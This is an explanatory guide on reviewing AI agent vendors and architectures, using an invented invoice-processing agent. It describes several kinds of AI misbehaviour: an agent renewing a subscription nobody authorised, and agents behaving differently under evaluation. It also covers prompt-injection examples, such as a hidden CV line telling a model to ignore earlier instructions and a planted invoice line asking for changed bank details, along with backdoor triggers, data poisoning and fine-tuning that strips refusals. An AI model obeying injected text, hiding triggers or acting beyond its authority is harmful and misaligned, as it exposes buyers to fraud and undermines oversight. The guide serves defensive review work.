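# Vendor and architecture reviews for AI systems: model sources, tool access and human approval

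## What vendor reviews and architecture reviews examine

A vendor review examines a supplier and its product through questions, documents and tests, before and during use. An architecture review examines how a system's parts, permissions, data flows and controls fit together in the buyer's own environment. Security teams did both long before they bought AI systems. The work has become harder mostly because of agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools with limited step-by-step human direction. A person still has to decide what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its own mistake, such as by sending a payment, before anyone checks it.

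In procurement, a vendor review is often called due diligence. *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026), a quick-start guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as researching all available and pertinent information about a supplier or product so that the buyer can make an informed decision. The assessment has five components: foreign ownership, control or influence; provenance (the documented origin and history of an item, including who changed it); resilience; foundational cyber practices; and supply chain tiers (the supplier's own suppliers, their suppliers, and so on). The guide was written for technology suppliers in general, but the list also suits AI companies well. Researching all available information is difficult, and NIST (2026) set a more modest target in its release note, the minimum amount of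 reasonable research before a buyer commits.

The buyer's security team usually leads a vendor review, while procurement staff manage the relationship and lawyers turn the answers into contract terms. The review produces a set of answers about the vendor, with supporting evidence for each, and a record of what the vendor could not or would not answer.

An architecture review examines the organisation's own system. OWASP's *Architecture Assessment*, part of a software security community's model for organisational self-assessment, starts with identifying the components of the application and its infrastructure. Reviewers then check the security mechanisms around those components and look for threats the design does not mitigate. Security architects tend to do this with the engineers who will connect the system and the people who own the business process. They produce a map of the system showing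 what each part can reach and which control protects each route. They can use the map to estimate the effective blast radius, which is the harm an agent could still cause despite enforced controls.

A buyer needs both a vendor review and an architecture review. Even if a scrupulous vendor sells a well-built agent, the customer can give it an administrator's password. A customer can also tightly restrict an agent's access without knowing who trained its model.

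### An invented example: the invoice agent

Consider an invented wholesaler that buys an agent to process supplier invoices. The company, the product and all the numbers are made up. The agent has six tools, a tool being a function an agent can call:

- read the accounts mailbox
- search contracts and orders
- edit supplier records, including bank details
- create payments
- send email
- run Python code

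The agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and makes about five tool calls for each, or roughly 10,000 in total. Each month, 120 of the invoices lead to payments above €10,000, and the agent also changes suppliers' bank details 40 times and sets up 10 new suppliers. A finance director would probably want to know about these 170 events, which are scattered among thousands of harmless lookups. The bank-detail changes deserve particular suspicion because a fraudster who can change a real supplier's details can divert payments without forging an invoice.

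When the wholesaler asks which model the product runs on, the vendor replies that it is "proprietary". This could mean that the vendor trained the model from scratch or that it downloaded an existing one and adjusted it in a couple of days.

### The parts of an agent

The base model is the trained model that a vendor fine-tunes (trains further on narrower material, such as invoices) or builds a product on. Its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are stored in files that people can copy, alter and sign like any other files.

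A model by itself only produces output, mostly text. The harness is the software that connects it to its instructions, tools and execution environment. If the invoice model outputs a request to search the mailbox, the harness runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This repeats until the job ends. Buyers sometimes wrongly assume that a harness also confines the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that a harness does not inherently provide isolation, which depends on the environment where the agent runs and on the controls around it.

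Some tools are built into the product, and others come through an MCP server, which offers agents tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The wholesaler's contract search might be an MCP server, operated by the wholesaler, the agent's vendor or a third company. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills in dollars. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to access the mailbox and the payment system.

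Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, harness, tools and environment working together, and that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Even impressive safety results for a vendor's model therefore cover only part of what a reviewer needs to assess.

### What an ordinary software review misses

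Much of the ordinary review still applies to AI systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, points out that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and tells organisations to handle their security within existing frameworks instead of inventing a separate discipline. Unpatched libraries and a shared password cause the same problems in an invoice agent as in any other program. But a team that runs only its usual checks will overlook some things.

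These reviews examine, among other things, the model itself. A reviewer who reads source code, or pays someone to read it, has a fair chance of spotting a line that sends the supplier list to an outsider, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Chris Olah, who describes generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". Researchers set the conditions but cannot always predict what capabilities emerge. If the makers can't fully predict a model's behaviour, a customer is very unlikely to be able to deduce it from the files.

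The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in separate guidance on AI supply chains, describes how an attacker might exploit this opacity by planting a hidden trigger in a model, which then behaves abnormally only when the trigger appears. Such changes are hard to detect before testing, and may well be hard to detect during testing too, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to enter it. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the model's weights, where antivirus software may not look. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note in the agent guidance that the same prompt can lead an agent to take different actions on different runs, and that some agents behave differently when they are being evaluated. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for an AI system than for conventional software such as a payroll program, and reviewers have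 to rely more on provenance.

Incoming content is another gap because it can contain prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. The invented invoice agent has the same weakness, with more money at risk. Anyone can email an accounts mailbox, and an attached invoice could contain a hidden line asking the agent to change a supplier's bank details.

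David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as security people often do. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries so that the database never interprets the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, he argues, because they process instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. Filters and special training make an attack less likely to work, but the weakness may never go away entirely, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

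David C proposes calling such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In practice, this means estimating harm as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the invoice agent's tools, an attacker could edit bank details and create payments.

The last gap concerns credentials. A conventional access review checks that an account exists for a good reason, that it has the right role and that only its owner can log in. OpenAI uses a scenario about an invoice agent, with no attacker involved, to show why this isn't enough. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier may be permitted and the amount within the limit. Every technical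 check passes, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a worse case, in which an attacker exploits a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action in them. Both examples are hypothetical and aren't evidence of how often this happens, but they show that a valid login doesn't prove the company wanted the action, so a reviewer needs evidence of both.

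### Who is responsible for which part

The division of labour depends on who runs the agent. OpenAI distinguishes agents that a company operates on infrastructure it controls from agents that a provider operates on its own platform. Setting the two side by side gives roughly this:

| | The buyer runs the agent | The vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Model provider | Vendor, or a model provider behind it |
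| The harness and the environment it runs in | Buyer | Vendor |
| Keeping customers' data apart on the agent platform | Does not arise on the buyer's own systems | Vendor |
| Credentials | Buyer | Vendor protects those it holds; buyer limits what they allow |
| Which data and systems the agent may use | Buyer | Buyer |
| Which actions need approval | Buyer | Buyer |

The bottom two rows do not change. Microsoft also says that customers of its AI services must set up their own governance and oversight in every deployment model and remain responsible for identity and access. It is hard to see who else could do this, since no vendor knows which of the wholesaler's suppliers should worry a finance manager. But both companies sell AI and would naturally prefer the customer to carry the responsibility, so one might discount their position a little.

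Mixed arrangements cause the most confusion. Suppose the vendor hosts the invoice agent, and the wholesaler installs a small connector on its own network so that the agent can reach the accounting system. The vendor's agent starts every request, but the wholesaler is still responsible for securing the connector. OpenAI states this explicitly, but each side could easily assume that the other installs the patches. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) has published a five-layer framework for dividing such duties, with separate specifications for AI sold as finished software, as a platform and as bare infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its supply-chain guidance that ambiguity about shared responsibilities can leave gaps in security, and recommends writing the split into the contract. Filling in a table like the one above with people's names is an easy way to start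 either review.

### Who asks for these reviews

Government cyber agencies now offer guidance for these reviews in two documents. The supply-chain guidance dates from 16 October 2025, and the Australian Signals Directorate updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed it. It covers training data, models, software, hardware and third-party services, and pairs each risk with a key question, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" The agencies intend buyers to use this material when they question vendors, in practice often through a questionnaire. They also want buyers to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the models, data, software and services in an AI system.

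The second document is the agent guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it. It was published on 1 May 2026, according to the New Zealand release page, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The agencies advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition last modified on 10 September, keeps that sentence.

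The UK's NCSC also issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to work out what could go wrong with an agent's prompts, tools and networks before deploying it, and not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The agency has yet to publish its formal guidance.

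All of this is advice. Taken literally, the sentence about low-risk tasks rules out the wholesaler's purchase of an invoice agent, because changing bank details and paying suppliers are sensitive, high-risk tasks. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners open the same document by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also include recommendations on human approval for high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to use agents for such actions. Their conclusion is milder than the opening, advising organisations to deploy agents incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all.

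The low-risk rule is probably best read as a default, and a buyer who departs from it should explain why. The hypothetical wholesaler could start with an agent that only matches invoices against orders, although even that agent would have to read commercial correspondence. If the wholesaler wants the full product, which can edit bank details and create payments, it has to show which controls make the risk tolerable. The obvious candidate is an approval point, a step in the workflow where an action cannot complete until a named person agrees.

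## How to set the depth of a review and weigh a vendor's answers

Most security teams cannot examine every product thoroughly. Kiteworks cites a 2026 survey by ProcessUnity of nearly 1,500 risk practitioners, in which six in ten organisations took at least four months to complete a single vendor assessment. On average they assessed only 36% of their suppliers. Both companies sell products in this market, so they may overstate the problem. Still, a team that spends as long reviewing a tool for rewriting marketing copy as it does reviewing an invoice agent will have too little time for the invoice agent.

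### Light, standard and full reviews

A reviewer can sort most products with four questions:

1. What is the most sensitive data the product can read?
2. Can it change anything, for instance by editing a record, sending a message, spending money or running code?
3. Can it make any of these changes before a person approves that particular change?
4. Could staff undo the worst change cheaply and completely?

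The worst answers should determine the review tier, because an average would hide them. A product that handles non-sensitive data and makes mostly trivial edits still needs a full review if it can also empty a bank account.

| Tier | Products that belong in it | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Read only public or trivial data and change nothing | Reads the vendor's public documents and terms, and confirms that the product really is this limited |
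| Standard | Read confidential business data, or make changes that staff can undo or that a person approves one by one | Sends a questionnaire, reads audit reports and checks the product's permissions |
| Full | Can make a hard-to-undo change without specific approval, or read data whose leak would do lasting harm | Does everything in a standard review, inspects technical evidence, runs tests and maps the whole system |

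A tool that rewrites public product descriptions gets a light review. The cut-down invoice agent, which only matches invoices against orders, gets a standard review because it reads commercial correspondence but changes nothing. The invented wholesaler's full product belongs in the top tier because banks only sometimes recover a payment sent to a fraudster, so the review shouldn't rely on recovery.

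Reviewers tend to place products at too low a review level when they count an approval step that the vendor has mentioned but nobody has seen working, or when they forget that sending an email is a change, and one that can't be undone if the email contains a supplier's prices.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has published a scheme to compare with these tiers. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* separates agency, meaning the actions a system is allowed to take, from autonomy, meaning how far it can decide and act without a person. It sorts systems into four scopes and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

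- **Scope 1:** the agent looks up free times, and the user books the meeting.
- **Scope 2:** the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees.
- **Scope 3:** the user asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without checking back.
- **Scope 4:** nobody asks. The agent reads a summary of a web conference, finds that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and books it.

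A later AWS post, *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, gives a test for telling scope 2 from scope 3. A system that can modify anything without a human explicitly approving that specific action belongs in scope 3 or higher. The invoice agent edits supplier records and creates payments, and the vendor has not yet shown that a person approves each one, so it is at least scope 3. It is arguably scope 4 if an arriving email is enough to start it, but both scopes lead to a full review.

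Suppose the wholesaler then requires approval for the 170 events a month that would worry its finance director. The agent would be much safer, but it would stay in scope 3 because it would still pay the smaller invoices without approval. The scopes are useful for deciding how closely to review a product, but they are too coarse for judging whether a control has helped.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang (2025) objects that AWS mixes up what an agent can do with how independently it works. An agent that only reads, but does so around the clock on its own initiative, does not fit well on a single scale of scopes. It can still gather sensitive records and leak them, so "no agency" is a misleading name for read-only systems. Huang instead gives an agent 1 point for reading, 2 for writing or 3 for both, and multiplies this by 1 to 3 for independence. The invoice agent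 scores 9, the maximum, and would drop to 6 if people approved its high-risk actions.

Huang's score reflects the improvement, but the multiplication makes it look more precise than it is. An agent that reads continuously without supervision scores 3, and so does one that reads and writes with a person approving everything. The score is also the same for canteen menus and medical records, though Huang lists data sensitivity and the business impact of errors as further factors. Neither classification includes reversibility, which is the main reason to keep the four questions above.

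### The standard questionnaires

A standard or full review usually includes a questionnaire. The buyer can base it on the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of things an organisation should have in place to secure an AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, released version 1.1 in June 2026. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 of these control objectives in 18 domains. One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls on matters such as poisoned models, prompt injection and protection of the weights.

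The matching questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions. Vendors can fill it in about themselves, and buyers can use it to assess vendors. A sample question on the release page, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor with poor policies could truthfully answer yes, so a reviewer should spend most of the reading time on the section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence.

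The controls behind the questions can be very broad. The full text of control AIS-11, for example, is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) makes it more concrete by directing auditors to find out whether the model supports agent-like behaviour such as planning actions, inspect its built-in safeguards such as refusals, and read the documentation of its intended use and limits. These are sensible checks on the company that trained a model, but they would not show the wholesaler whether a payment can go out unapproved, because that depends on the harness and the payment system.

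The AICM deals with this by assigning controls to five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, a company running the layer that coordinates models and tools), and AI customer. The invoice agent's vendor is an application provider and the wholesaler is an AI customer. The reviewer doesn't yet know whether the vendor is also the model provider. A reviewer should settle the roles before sending 320 questions, or the vendor can reasonably answer many of them with "not our responsibility".

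Some vendors have published their answers in the alliance's public registry through its STAR for AI programme. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, the vendor submits its own AI-CAIQ, with no outside audit, and can also earn a badge by having an automated tool, Valid-AI-ted, grade the answers. Level 2 adds an independent assessment. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, vendors needed certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, when Level 2 launched in November 2025. Vendors can now also qualify through ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 audit.

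THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that the grader exists because vendors' self-assessments of cloud services had varied in quality and readers often had to interpret them. Automated grading should weed out vague and incomplete answers. But it grades what the vendor wrote, so a well-written false answer would presumably score well. A buyer who sees a STAR for AI badge should therefore look up its level first.

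Other vendors will offer a general questionnaire that they filled in for an earlier customer, often the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) or the alliance's CAIQ for cloud services. The CAIQ follows a cloud matrix that has no Model Security domain, so a vendor can complete it without addressing that domain's 13 controls. Shared Assessments developed the SIG in 2005, well over a decade before language-model agents existed, so a buyer who receives a completed SIG should check the edition and search it for anything about models, prompt injection or the actions an agent can take.

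Even the AI-CAIQ contains nothing about the wholesaler's suppliers or payment limits, so the reviewer needs to add a page of questions about the particular product, covering which base model it uses, what each tool can do and which actions need a person's approval.

### Whether the answers predict security

Insurers have the best data on this, because they hold companies' answers and their later claims. In a 2023 study, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' security self-assessments with their claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. It reduced the answers to yes or no and, for each question, divided the probability of a claim among organisations that said no by the probability among those that said yes. A result of 2 means that the "no" group was twice as likely to have a claim.

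The highest result was 5.58, for software that automatically enforces secure settings across a company's systems. Tools for managing administrator rights on individual computers came next at 2.92, and the result for annual staff phishing exercises was 1.76. So self-reported answers seem to carry some information about security.

How informative an answer is depends on whether it is yes or no. In Marsh McLennan's data, 96% of organisations answered yes to the question that scored 5.58. If that share holds for the group with claims data, an organisation that answered yes has an estimated chance of a claim only about 15% below the average, while one that answered no has nearly five times the average chance. When a vendor's answers are mostly yes, reviewers should probably start with the exceptions.

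The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, show another weakness of yes/no questions. Three questions about it scored 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, where a score below 1 means that organisations answering yes had slightly more claims. Organisations that answered yes to all three scored 1.44. Marsh McLennan concluded that the control has a strong effect only when a company uses it broadly.

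The study's analysts considered each control separately, but a company that is careful about one thing is usually careful about others, so the ratios cannot show that a control prevented anything. They also did not check whether the answers were true.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a meta-review of 18 studies from industry and academia, also found that how an organisation implements a control seemed to matter more than whether it has the control, which is all a yes/no answer records. In one study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%, yet in Marsh McLennan's company-level data it was the weakest of 11 controls. Inconsistent use within companies may explain part of this gap, though the companies may also have faced more capable attackers. According to the meta-review, questionnaires cover a company's whole network but give much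 poorer data than scans of its internet-facing systems, which cover only part of it.

Marsh McLennan has since repeated the exercise with responses from thousands of organisations. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that multi-factor authentication had become too common to distinguish companies well. For software that detects attacks on laptops and workstations, each additional 25% of coverage was associated with a further reduction in risk.

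None of this research is about AI products, and the Marsh McLennan studies link a company's answers to its own insurance claims, not to its customers' losses. Asking about extent is one lesson that probably still applies to AI vendors. "What share of the agent's payments wait for a person's approval?" is a better question than "Do you support human approval?"

### The case against questionnaires

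Questionnaires have many critics. One of the harsher articles, *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the AI-CAIQ. It acknowledges that questionnaires were once the best option available, but argues that answering them keeps sellers from more valuable security work. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of Danish software companies, also describes the burden on suppliers, who have to answer similar but not identical questions from one large customer after another.

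A vendor's answers also become outdated. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that annual questionnaires and one-off audits don't show buyers how a vendor's risk changes between reviews. This is a particular problem with AI products because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing how the product looks to the customer.

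These are good reasons to distrust a completed questionnaire, but sending one is still useful because it creates a dated, written record. If the vendor states in March that no large payment can leave without approval, and one does in June, the buyer can point to the written answer rather than argue over what a salesperson promised on a call. The buyer can also attach the answers to the contract so that they bind the vendor. Another ISACA article warns that this may achieve little if the contract caps the vendor's liability far below the cost of a serious incident, as contracts typically do.

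Questionnaires sometimes also help the vendor. Companies in the Danish study could use them to find their own weak spots. A short questionnaire whose answers someone checks is probably more useful to everyone than one with 320 questions whose answers are filed unchecked.

### Ranking the evidence

Checking an answer means finding out what supports it. Evidence falls into five rough grades, listed here from weakest to strongest with the invoice agent's payment approvals as the example:

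1. **A bare assertion.** The vendor writes that large payments require approval.
2. **An internal document.** The vendor shares a design document describing the approval step. Somebody has at least thought about it, though the document may describe a plan or last year's product.
3. **An independent audit.** An outside firm examined the control, for a system and a period that the vendor helped to define.
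4. **A technical artefact the buyer can check.** The vendor provides an export of the live permissions, which shows whether the agent's credential can release a payment.
5. **A test the buyer runs.** The reviewer has the agent create a large payment, leaves it unapproved and looks in the payment system to see whether any money moved.

The order depends on the question. The wholesaler cannot test which of the vendor's employees can open stored invoices, so an audit may be the best evidence available. Test results also become outdated, since they cover one version of the product with one set of settings.

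For a light review, the vendor's assertions are usually enough. In a standard review, a document or an audit should support the most important answers. A full review calls for an artefact or a test for any control the decision to buy depends on. If the wholesaler is buying the invoice agent only because large payments wait for a person's approval, it needs to see the agent hold a large payment until someone approves it.

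### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Vendors answer many security questions by attaching a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. The report always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type I report, the auditors assess the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, they also assess whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and list the exceptions they found. A Type II report is decent evidence, for example, that a vendor closes the accounts of departing employees.

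The vendor writes the system description that the auditors examine, and can leave its own suppliers' controls out of the audit. For the invoice agent, that might exclude whoever runs the model. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing model providers, auditors should confirm that the scope includes the environments where the company trains and deploys its models, and that audits take place at least once a year and cover major changes such as a new model architecture. Buyers can check the same things.

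After the scope of a SOC 2 report, the reviewer should read the exceptions and then the controls that the vendor assumes the customer will operate. People often skip the list of customer controls, though it may be the most useful part of the report for an architecture review. The SOC 2 criteria don't require anyone to test whether a model follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk were early to post theirs in the STAR registry. The alliance says such a certificate demonstrates that the management system exists. That is useful to know, but a vendor could follow an exemplary risk process and still decide that unapproved payments of €9,000 are acceptable, even if the wholesaler disagrees.

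By Bregkou's count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the AICM's 247 control objectives, partly covers 97 and omits 5. These figures measure overlap between the two texts, not how well any certified vendor has implemented the controls. She counted 104 omissions in AIUC-1, a newer certification specifically for AI agents. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of these objectives, on matters such as physical security and staff, to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. If a vendor offers only an AIUC-1 certificate, the buyer therefore still needs evidence about its ordinary security.

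Another ISACA article notes that certified organisations have suffered breaches too, and suggests reading a certificate as a sign of intention and effort. Vendors also pay their own auditors, and one participant in the Danish interviews said their company could not use its audit in marketing for this reason. That seems a little severe, since somebody has to pay and an outside audit is still better than none.

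### One question, two answers

Suppose the wholesaler asks the vendor, "Can the agent act without approval?" Both answers below are invented.

The weak answer is "No. Our platform supports human-in-the-loop workflows, and customers remain in control at all times." Here, "supports" only means that an approval feature exists. The feature may be off by default, or it may cover payments but not changes to bank details. The reviewer also doesn't learn who can switch it off.

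In a strong answer, the vendor admits that the agent does most of its work without approval, including reading the mailbox, searching contracts, sending email and running code. A named approver must approve every change to bank details and every payment above a limit the customer sets. The payment service enforces the limit, so the agent cannot get past it by ignoring its instructions. Only an administrator can change the limit, and a log records each change. Approval requests expire after 48 hours if nobody responds. The vendor attaches an export of the agent's permissions and offers a test account.

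This answer is better mainly because the reviewer could prove it wrong if it were false. The natural next questions are which credentials the agent's Python code can use and whether that code could reach the payment service by another route. An approval step on the "create payments" tool is of little use if a few lines of code can create a payment without it.

With the limit at €10,000, the reviewer then uses the test account to have the agent prepare a payment of €10,001. They leave it unapproved for more than 48 hours and check the payment service's own records, because the agent's report that the payment is waiting would be another assertion. They repeat the test with a change of bank details and file the results with the date, product version and settings. If the vendor won't provide a test account or the permissions, the reviewer records the strong answer as an assertion.

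## How to establish where the model came from

When the invented wholesaler asked which model its invoice agent runs on, the vendor answered "proprietary". A vendor can truthfully say this about a model it adapted from someone else's, and customers may never learn where the model came from. The best-documented example involves a popular coding tool.

### Cursor's Composer 2

On 19 March 2026, Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released the model Composer 2. It described the model as "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning", but didn't say which base model. The US House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), which later investigated, wrote to the company that an independent developer had identified the base model within hours.

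According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record the requests passing through it. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, which means anyone can download its weights. The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly did so again.

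Anysphere then confirmed the finding, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, so the company did disclose its base model, though late. Moonshot said that Cursor had authorised access to the model through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. It is less clear whether Cursor complied with the licence. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* points to a clause that requires covered products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, while Cursor's interface said only "Composer 2".

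A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. A customer with rules about suppliers' countries would still want to know about the Kimi base, even if Cursor understandably thought of the result as its own model. According to the technical report, Cursor compared possible base models on coding knowledge, tracking of program state, prediction of Cursor's own code and running costs. These criteria don't cover security, so a customer who cared about the base model's security would have had to ask about it separately.

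According to the committees' letter, a SOC 2 Type II report covered the relevant Cursor systems. The report didn't help customers identify the base model, because such an audit doesn't require a company to name it. Fynn's method also needed some luck, since the request had to pass through the user's own computer and carry a revealing name. The wholesaler couldn't use that method and has to ask the vendor, because a hosted invoice agent calls its model from the vendor's servers.

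### Six questions for the vendor

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which base model do you use, and which exact version? | The full name, size and release date, with hashes of the files | "Proprietary", or only the name of a model family |
| 2. Who trained it, and under what licence do you use it? | The developer's name, the licence text and how the vendor meets its conditions | "It's open source" |
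| 3. Who fine-tuned it, and on what data? | The company that did the work, the sources of the data and who could add to them | The vendor knows how much data it used but not where it came from |
| 4. Where does the model run? | The hosting company, the country and every company that can see the prompts | "In the cloud", or the address of the head office |
| 5. Which other models can handle a request? | A list, with the conditions that trigger each model and its share of traffic | "We route every request to the best model" |
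| 6. Do you or your suppliers train on customer data? | A contractual "no" that also covers suppliers, logs and user feedback | "We may use data to improve our services" |

The first question is there because a fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses from its base. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research in which attack prompts optimised against a base model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts optimised against unrelated models did. If someone publishes an attack on the invoice agent's base model, the wholesaler would want to know that the attack may also work on its agent. The exact version matters because developers often release several models under nearly the same name.

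A vendor that breaches a model's licence could lose the right to use the model, and the wholesaler would then lose its invoice agent. Licence terms also change. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) note that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A vendor who says only that the model is open source may not have read the licence.

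The third question is about fine-tuning, which can cheaply undo the base developer's safety work. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' report by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes fine-tuning of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The fine-tuning cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the model's refusal rates from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A vendor can undo safety work by accident or on purpose, so the base developer's test results may be a poor guide to how the finished product behaves.

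Attackers can also plant harmful examples in fine-tuning data, a risk known as data poisoning. The Australian Signals Directorate lists this as a key question: "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered ..." It recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until automated tests have scanned it. The question is hard for an invoice company to answer if it trains on invoices that earlier customers received, because anyone who could email those customers an invoice could write some of the training data.

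Reviewers shouldn't expect a complete list of training documents, because vendors treat training data as a trade secret. Cursor describes the extra text it used for Composer 2 only as a large mix dominated by code. Its successor, Composer 2.5, is also built on Kimi K2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Reviewers can reasonably accept categories of data instead, if the vendor explains who could add to each category and what it did to check the data.

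In their letter to Anysphere, the committees asked the company to identify every company that processes users' content, along with its parent company, its country of incorporation and the physical location of its servers. A reviewer can ask a vendor for the same details about hosting, since the vendor's own address doesn't provide them.

The question about other models covers overflow, when a busy system sends requests elsewhere, and fallback, when the main model fails. The replacement model receives the same invoices and can use the same tools, but the reviewer may never have tested it. If 2% of requests go to a fallback at random, the chance that 50 test requests all miss it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The real chance is probably higher, because overflow happens at busy times and reviewers seldom run tests during the month-end rush.

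The last question matters because a model may memorise its training data. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can extract this data from a finished model. In the wholesaler's case, it might include suppliers' prices. The Directorate suggests that the contract restrict the use of customer data for training. The reviewer should also look for exceptions, because a vendor may answer "no" on its sales page even though its contracts allow several. The committees asked Anysphere for every contractual exception that would allow its suppliers to retain, log or train on users' code.

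### Checking the files

Someone could alter a model between its developer and the company that runs it, or hide code in the file that runs when a program opens it. The Australian Signals Directorate's key question here is "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A good answer begins with hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and a change to even one weight produces a completely different string. Whoever downloads the model should take these steps:

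1. Find the hash that the developer published, preferably somewhere other than the download page. An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash beside it.
2. Calculate the hash of every downloaded file, usually with a function called SHA-256.
3. Compare the two sets, and don't load the model if any hash differs.
4. Store the hashes and repeat the calculation on the machine that will run the model.

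An AIBOM is a sensible place to store them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format with a field for them.

A digital signature shows who published a model, while a matching hash shows only that two files are identical. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list, which the publisher signs. A recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The recipient must also specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature in their own name.

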